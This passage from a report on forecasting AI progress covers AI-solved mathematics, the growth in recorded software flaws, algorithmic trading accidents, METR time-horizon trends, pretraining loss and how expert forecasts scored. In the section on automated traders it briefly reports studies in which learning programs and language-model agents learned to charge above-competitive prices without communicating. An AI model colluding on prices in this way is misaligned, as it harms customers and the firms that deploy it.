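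This work is much slower than finding the proofs. Tao ranked the three November results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof was readable, the Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof existed only as computer code. Aaronson thinks it might take people years to understand some of the new solutions. A forecaster who counts solved problems would miss this delay, because the count, though easy to extrapolate, no longer shows how much mathematicians understand. Tao argues that solving problems was always a stand-in for more valuable goals, and that it worked well only while proofs were scarce.

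Mathematicians' reactions vary. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who works on percolation theory, found that OpenAI claimed in its October release to have settled every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. "I expected to see a few of them in the list," he wrote, "But not all of them." Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, quotes him but thinks mathematicians should look for new questions. He says the papers contained some tremendous ideas, though they were atrociously written and some were wrong. He worries more that people will abandon a subject once its famous problem is solved. Interest in finite groups cooled after mathematicians announced their classification in 1983, although one case took another two decades to prove and rich questions remained.

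Universities, journals and conferences have moved more slowly than individual researchers. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that AI can produce a decent result within an hour, and proposes that departments judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination than by papers alone. In December, the organizers of FOCS, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, were still surveying researchers about how the conference should change. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) expects the community to spend more of its effort deciding which questions are worth asking.

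Tao gives three reasons why mathematics changed before other fields. People agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check it. Finding a proof requires no physical experiment. AI systems also have a huge amount of good digital material to train on. He finds current AI far weaker at tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

The results have had little effect outside mathematics so far. In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some to become useful once people understood them. Tao had noted earlier that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change weather forecasting, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. Encryption may soon be an exception, since Aaronson expects some new algorithms to break encryption that people now rely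 on.

### Software flaws and the people who fix them

Software security shares some of the features that made mathematics change early. The material is digital, and a program can often confirm a flaw by triggering it. Clubic (2026) reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

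Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed, so the count of all flaws exaggerates the danger. But if that share stays the same while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws grows at the same rate. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers use, more than twice as many as in 2025.

After a flaw is found, somebody must understand it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it. Some large companies have sped up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Elsewhere, fixes lag far behind discoveries. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported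 to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of those flaws were marked as fixed, though maintainers may have had little time to fix the newest ones.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the ones it had seen (CyberScoop 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The change has mostly been in speed and scale, so a security team that had planned for ordinary attacks in 2025 would have had the right plan but perhaps too few people to carry it out.

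### Automated traders in 2010

Large numbers of programs have interacted in financial markets for much longer, though they were far simpler than today's AI agents. The best-known accident is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

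The main US share indexes were already down more than 4% that day. At 2:32 p.m., a large investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold even faster.

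Within minutes, the indexes fell another 5% to 6%. At 2:45, the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling a little longer, but most were back near their earlier prices by 3:00. By then, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds had taken place at prices at least 60% above or below their level a few minutes earlier.

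By this account, a person's decision to sell started the trouble, and the interaction between programs that each followed a simple rule made it much worse. Someone testing the selling program would have missed the danger if trading volume in the test market didn't depend on the program's own sales.

Simpler programs can get into a similar loop. Baronchelli recounts that in 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that tracked each other's prices, and the price of a biology textbook reached $23,698,655.93. Suppose one program always matches its rival's price and the other always charges 27% more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 1.27, so 52 rounds take it from $100 to about $25 million. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but each seller knew only the rule their own program followed.

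Both episodes ended without lasting damage to the economy, partly because people could see that the prices were absurd. Programs that settle on prices only slightly too high would be harder to notice, and the effect could spread through an economy for years without a crash like the one on May 6. Baronchelli cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes in the instructions' wording affected how far prices rose.

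### Calm national statistics

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 (HRD America, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). In the third quarter, output per hour worked grew 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*).

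AI's largest measured contribution to US GDP so far comes from building data centers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that this construction has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes to imports, which don't count as US output. Including the effects of the accompanying rise in share prices, the total is about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

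All of this is consistent with the upheaval in mathematics. Braverman estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians, or about one in 20,000 of the country's workers. If they all lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would not visibly change. The productivity figure excludes most of them because it covers businesses but not the government and nonprofit institutions that run most universities.

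Software security is different because flaws affect almost every business, but GDP measures it poorly too. When a company hires people to fix flaws in its systems, the spending can add to GDP even if the company is no safer than before. The steady total number of jobs may also hide losses, such as those among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

### Slow diffusion or a delayed shift

Economists could explain why the statistics show little change so far in two ways. AI's effects may spread slowly, because organizations need years to change how they work, check what agents produce and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Or firms may gain little until agents can handle nearly a whole job, and then many may switch to agents quickly, as in the firm-size model of Imas and colleagues.

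The backlog of unfixed flaws and unread proofs supports the view that change will be slow. Agents have sped up one step of the work, and the results then wait for people to do the next. But mathematics also gives some support to the idea of a sudden shift. A proof with a missing step doesn't count as a proof, so an agent that improves steadily from 80% to 95% of what a problem requires still can't solve it. With a little more improvement, it can. Some jobs may work the same way, if a firm can't save much by automating only part of them.

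How long these delays last depends largely on whether AI can also do the steps that now wait for people. Astra helped Moshkovitz to read a proof and turned the Navier–Stokes argument into checkable code in 17 hours. If agents could write, test and install software fixes reliably, the backlog could disappear soon afterwards. But people would still have to trust agents with changes to hospital or banking systems, and building that trust may take longer than improving the agents.

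Another calm year would be only weak evidence for the slow-diffusion reading. Suppose a forecaster considers the two readings equally likely. The delayed-shift reading implies a 20% chance each year of a visible break in the national statistics, and the slow-diffusion reading implies none. After one calm year, the odds are 5 to 4 in favor of slow diffusion, and after five they are about 3 to 1. The past few years are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because a sudden shift was less likely when agents were much weaker.

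Evidence from inside firms and industries would separate the two readings sooner:

| What to measure | If diffusion is slow | If a sudden shift is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in firms that use agents for part of their work | Grow steadily as use rises | Stay small until a firm reorganizes almost completely |
| Costs of new firms that rely almost wholly on agents | Stay above those of established rivals | Fall toward rivals' costs, then below them |
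| Time between finding a software flaw and fixing it | Shortens gradually | Drops sharply once agents can do the whole repair |
| Response to a much better model | Industries change at different times | Many industries change within months |

The costs of new firms may be the most useful of these, because they could reveal an approaching threshold before established firms cut any jobs. Pay is worth watching too, because it could fall without any change in employment figures. In one version of the model by Imas and colleagues, AI about as capable as an average person cuts specialists' wages by 30% while everyone keeps a job.

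For most of the economy, the case for slow change currently looks stronger. Mathematicians could adopt AI quickly because a computer can check a proof, a failed attempt harms nobody, and no customer or regulator has to approve the result. Few industries meet these conditions. A sudden shift would most likely appear first in those that come closest, such as parts of software development.

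## Extending trend lines

Forecasters have little history of AI agents at work to go on, but they do have several years of measurements of what AI models can do. The simplest way to use these measurements is trend extrapolation, which has four steps:

1. Choose a quantity that testers have measured in the same way for many models.
2. Fit a curve to the measurements. If the quantity grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm rises in a straight line.
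3. Extend the curve to the date of interest.
4. State the error.

The last and hardest step in extending a trend line is estimating the chance that the trend will break. Statisticians can calculate the error that comes from noisy measurements and an uncertain slope, but they can't calculate the chance of a break from data in which the trend has never broken.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

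Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at the number. The version of the test from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and a program scores every attempt. Software engineers try each task, usually about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times, so it relied on an expert's value instead. Each AI model then tries the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

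ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

- p is the chance that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- α (alpha) is higher for more capable models.
- β (beta) shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β. If t is in minutes, α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, then log₂ t is 8 and the time horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of only 52 minutes, so this model shouldn't do important four-hour jobs unsupervised.

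Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. METR estimates the horizons without using the dates, so the method does not force the points to fall along a straight line. The exponential growth is an observed pattern, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it.

### How errors in the rate compound

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

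If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months. The table applies this formula to METR's published rates.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 11-fold |
| Models since 2023, as of January 2026 | 4.3 months | 48-fold |
| Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 2.9 months | 300-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 100-fold |

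The first and last doubling times differ by less than a factor of two, but the forecasts based on them differ by a factor of nine. After three years they would differ by a factor of 29. The middle rows come from one set of test results and differ only in the year the line starts. They also show that the shorter doubling time isn't new, because in January the data already contained doubling times both shorter and longer than 3.6 months.

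METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days. Over two years, this seemingly narrow range implies anything from 23-fold to 113-fold growth.

Errors in the measured horizons do less harm to a forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for engineers who failed tasks and for tasks with few recorded human completion times. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but at a 3.6-month doubling time this would shift a forecast date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a doubling time 10% longer or shorter would turn 100-fold growth over two years into 67-fold or 170-fold growth.

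The measured growth rate would also be too low if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Rapid growth makes regulation difficult even when the forecast is right. Suppose a regulator begins a year-long rule-making when the best public model has a horizon of 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. At a 3.6-month doubling time, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so the finished rule will apply to models with a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A regulator who trusts the trend can write the rule for those later models, but must defend it to people who have only seen the earlier ones.

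### When tests run out of hard tasks

Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November post that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Long tasks are expensive to build and time. The January version of the test had 31 tasks that took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

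When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At a 3.6-month doubling time, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take 13 months. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March already thought this was too low.

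METR's November update added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models did worse on the judgment tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. A trend measured on tasks that a program can score may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work such as choosing a research direction.

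Benchmarks scored as a percentage have the same problem sooner, because no model can score above 100%. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly grow by a constant factor of about 2.7 every six months. Its score will then go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A forecaster who extends the rise from 50% to 73% in a straight line will predict 119% a year later, while one who looks only at the last two scores may conclude that progress has stalled. Plotting the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), avoids both mistakes because they rise in a straight line throughout. METR uses this logistic scale for success rates. For quantities with no upper limit, such as time horizons, an ordinary logarithmic scale also turns growth by a constant factor into a straight line.

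The logistic scale also better reflects how much late gains matter. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the failures, though it adds only one percentage point. If a job has 100 steps and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake rises from 13% to 37%. The scale doesn't help when a benchmark is nearly exhausted, though. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score only 98%, and differences between the best models will depend on a handful of questions.

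Changing a chart's scale doesn't guarantee that equal distances on it represent equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has this property, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" partly reflect the choice of measure. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

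This matters for trends that start in 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. Some of the growth in the next two years came from crossing the easy stretch. The best models passed an hour in early 2025, so the easy stretch can't explain the growth since then.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can be measured without timing humans on tasks, and it can't reach a ceiling of 100% as a benchmark score can. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.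 He calls the loss log-perplexity.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the later model typically gave the right token a probability of 47%, up from 40% for GPT-4.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

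Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

The factor of seven is uncertain, partly because the steeper line covers less than a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact, but notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that the published scores may not correct for this. The change came nearly two years before the break, so it can't have caused the steep fall in 2026. But it could have made the earlier decline look too slow, because longer tokens are harder to predict. The true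 ratio would then be less than seven.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. On the January version of METR's test, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about five minutes and o3 had one of about two hours.

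Someone who followed only pretraining loss would therefore have concluded in late 2025 that OpenAI had made little progress since GPT-4, even though time horizons had doubled several times. In 2026 loss began to fall seven times faster, but the new doubling time for horizons is within the range METR had already published in January. Horizons may lag behind loss, METR's older tasks may have been too easy to show the acceleration, or a given fall in loss may now add less to what a model can do.

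### What to do when a trend breaks

After a break in a trend, a forecaster can extend the new rate, expect a return to the old one, or expect further acceleration. The data alone rarely show which is right, because few points come after the break.

The best argument for expecting a return to the old rate is that some causes of acceleration run out. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while that spending is a small part of the training budget, but not once it is most of the budget. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for a change in trend. Three accelerated around the time companies began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which is based on WeirdML, a test that allows a model five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that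 recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of setting. If so, the faster trend applies only to some kinds of work, and forecasters shouldn't extend it to the rest.

Progress may accelerate further because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if such gains compound. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

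This evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Even if the twofold estimate is right, it describes how much AI helps now, and bottlenecks in research could limit how much more it can help.

To see how far the three choices diverge, we can start each from a horizon of 27 hours today. The horizon doubles every seven months at the old rate and every 3.6 months at the new one. In the accelerating case, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

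| Assumption | Horizon after six months | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old rate | 49 hours | 11-fold |
| New rate continues | 86 hours | 100-fold |
| Further acceleration | 90 hours | 1,400-fold |

Averaging these forecasts would be misleading. If the three are equally likely, the mean is about 500-fold, which is far from all of them and depends almost entirely on the fastest. A forecaster would do better to report all three with a probability for each.

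Waiting for more data would only partly help. After six months, METR could easily tell a 49-hour horizon from an 86-hour one if it could measure horizons to within 20%, but not if the interval were as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. Even excellent tests could not distinguish 86 hours from 90, yet the paths that pass through those two values differ by a factor of 14 after two years.

The doubling times on the accelerating curve add up to 36 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in three years. A forecaster can read this as a sign that time horizons will stop being a useful measure, perhaps because a model that can do every task a person can do has no longest task. The exact date means little because it depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took 5% less, the date would be six years away.

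Some forecasters expect a slowdown instead. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026 and found that its inflection point, where growth is fastest in absolute terms, had already passed. METR had fitted the same kind of curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

Such disagreements are common because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, but one doubles every period while the other levels off at 100. After three periods they reach 8 and 7.5, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After ten periods they reach 1,024 and 91.

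So far, the evidence is against the early inflection point. The best horizon on METR's January list was 5.3 hours, and by November public models had gained about another 22 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but gains should shrink after an inflection point. Growth must still level off at some point if the measure has a ceiling. The S-curve was a reasonable shape to fit, but the data weren't enough to locate the ceiling.

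### From longer tasks to effects on the world

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not show what AI can do in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an agent succeeds if its code passes a set of tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions by recent agents.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. He compares horizons based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the trend-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies, so the gap is widening. If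 it stayed constant at 33-fold, real work would remain about 18 months behind the benchmark at the current doubling time.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam estimated the trend-based horizons from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index because METR had not measured them directly. He also answers critics who point out that some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete one task in six, a model would need to succeed at 96% of the others to reach an 80% success rate overall. But impossible tasks are part of real work, and employers have to deal with them too.

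Pretraining loss is even further removed from practical results. Pachocki said afterwards that mathematical breakthroughs began at a loss of about 0.76, but a forecaster who had predicted that number exactly would not have known which capabilities would come with it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." Trend lines are therefore more useful for forecasting how fast a known measure will change than what kind of change will follow.

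Whether anyone uses a capable model depends partly on things that time horizons don't measure, such as how long its work takes to check. Suppose an accounting firm gives an agent jobs that take a person 27 hours, and the agent gets half of them right. The firm needs two attempts, on average, for each finished job, and someone must check both. If each check takes five hours, the firm spends ten hours of staff time instead of 27. If each takes 14 hours, the total is 28, and the firm is better off without the agent. A new model with the same time horizon could halve the checking time, and the firm might then adopt it at once.

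Forecasting effects on an economy also requires predicting how many copies will run and how many firms will use them. If a forecaster knows task length, the number of copies and the rate of adoption each to within a factor of three, and the effect is proportional to their product, the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 27. Institutions add to the difficulty because their responses often follow no trend. A court flooded with AI-drafted claims might struggle for years, or it might raise its filing fee and have a manageable caseload again within a month.

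## Scored forecasts by experts, superforecasters and AI systems

People can allow for things that a trend line leaves out, such as a new law, a power shortage or a court that raises its filing fee. In surveys and tournaments, they state that judgment as a probability, a date or a range, which others can check later. In the forecasts about AI that can now be checked, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they rightly expected it to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026.

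### What forecasters expected AI to do

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, as Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

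By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

An analysis for Open Philanthropy also found that participants in an earlier AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks. Crowd forecasts are usually more accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarizes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

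*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger project that the institute now runs. Each month, the institute asks superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts to give numerical forecasts about AI and explain their reasons. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by this panel and others with 18 months of results. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. The panel's experts were more optimistic in 2025, and gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040. Todd, who also joined the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published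 a computer-checked proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem.

Forecasting only a few months ahead didn't help much. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI solved one in September. This result alone doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong, but it is evidence that 5% was too low. Suppose that in August we had thought there was a 90% chance that the right figure was 5% and a 10% chance that it was 50%. After the solution, we should think 50% slightly more likely than 5% to have been the right figure (53% to 47%).

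The misses in other areas were smaller but mostly in the same direction:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
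| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (medians of three groups) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a programming score of 33% for the end of 2025. Todd gives 53%, perhaps from a different set of problems. Both scores are at least as high as the 33% that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030.

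The experts' time-horizon forecasts went wrong by matching an old growth rate instead of the faster recent one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, the rate from 2019 to 2025. METR had already published a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023, which would have given nearly six hours, and Todd forecast six.

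The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight in three or four years would mean that the doubling time had lengthened to more than two years. The institute's summary shows no sign that such a slowdown had begun, and METR added the new record of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Some panelists may still have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or may have doubted that METR could go on measuring.

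Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two rates. The hedge was reasonable, but the faster trend continued. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

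Leaders of AI companies did well in the comparison. Todd finds that they were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Their forecasts help sell their products, so a good record over 18 months isn't a strong reason to trust their next forecasts.

### Were the forecasters unlucky?

Alexander reports that some forecasting experts don't think there is anything to explain. They have a point, because all five rows of the table depend partly on whether the faster trend continued. A forecaster who was wrong about that would have been wrong about most of the rows, so they are not five separate failures.

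Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey about benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also close on a test of AI research tasks. They were too low on simple computer use (60% against 72.6%) and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, and the FrontierMath record had just jumped from 2% to 24%, which may have led forecasters to expect more progress.

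Still, bad luck is a weak explanation for misses in the same direction in 2022, 2025 and 2026. Forecasters were also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI progress. For AI's ranking in a programming contest, readers could have answered "0 to 100", but they gave ranges so narrow and scattered that no possible answer would have fallen within more than half of them.

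Panelists expected AI progress to slow soon, and it did not. These results are probably most useful for correcting that tendency to predict a slowdown. A reader of the next survey could calculate the growth rate that each median implies, as above, and ask what would cause any slowdown it implies. Doubling every forecast would be a mistake, because progress may slow one day and doubling would then make the forecasts worse.

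### Why forecasters were right about the economy

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit, because many public figures had predicted otherwise, but theirs was the easier forecast. National statistics rarely change much in a year, so someone who always predicts that they will stay near their trend will be right in most years but will miss a sudden change.

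Two errors could also have cancelled out. A forecaster who expected weak AI, but thought strong AI would transform the economy immediately, would have predicted little economic change for the wrong reasons. Researchers have to ask forecasters what they would expect if AI became very capable to find out whether this happened.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports on a survey that did so. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered questions about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They first divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030:

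- In the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days, runs research laboratories with some supervision and writes high-quality novels. Robots can navigate homes and do basic tasks.
- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

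Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, for a total of 61%. The total was 62% for AI experts, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters. The groups disagreed much less about AI's capabilities than public debate would suggest.

The median economist nevertheless expected ordinary growth of about 2.5% a year to 2050. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast rose to 3.5%, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade from 1992 to 2001. The extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be at 2.5%. The economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 in that scenario ran from 1.0% to 7.0%. Sytsma's average of 5.8% for Agent World is inside this range, while *GATE*'s 20% a year is far above it.

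Forecasts for workers changed more. The share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, economists expected it to fall to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall, or ten million jobs, to AI. The 80% interval for 2050 was 45.5% to 61%. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

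The economists were right about GDP partly because they underestimated AI, but also because they think even very capable AI would change growth slowly. They pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity, the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, an aging population, and trade wars. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

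Historical precedent is a good guide if AI resembles electricity, but it can't show whether AI does. One difference is that running another copy of an AI system can add a skilled worker, which running another electric motor couldn't. The argument about bottlenecks is stronger because it doesn't depend on an analogy, and the backlog of unread proofs and unfixed software flaws already supports it.

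### Forecasts that may never receive a score

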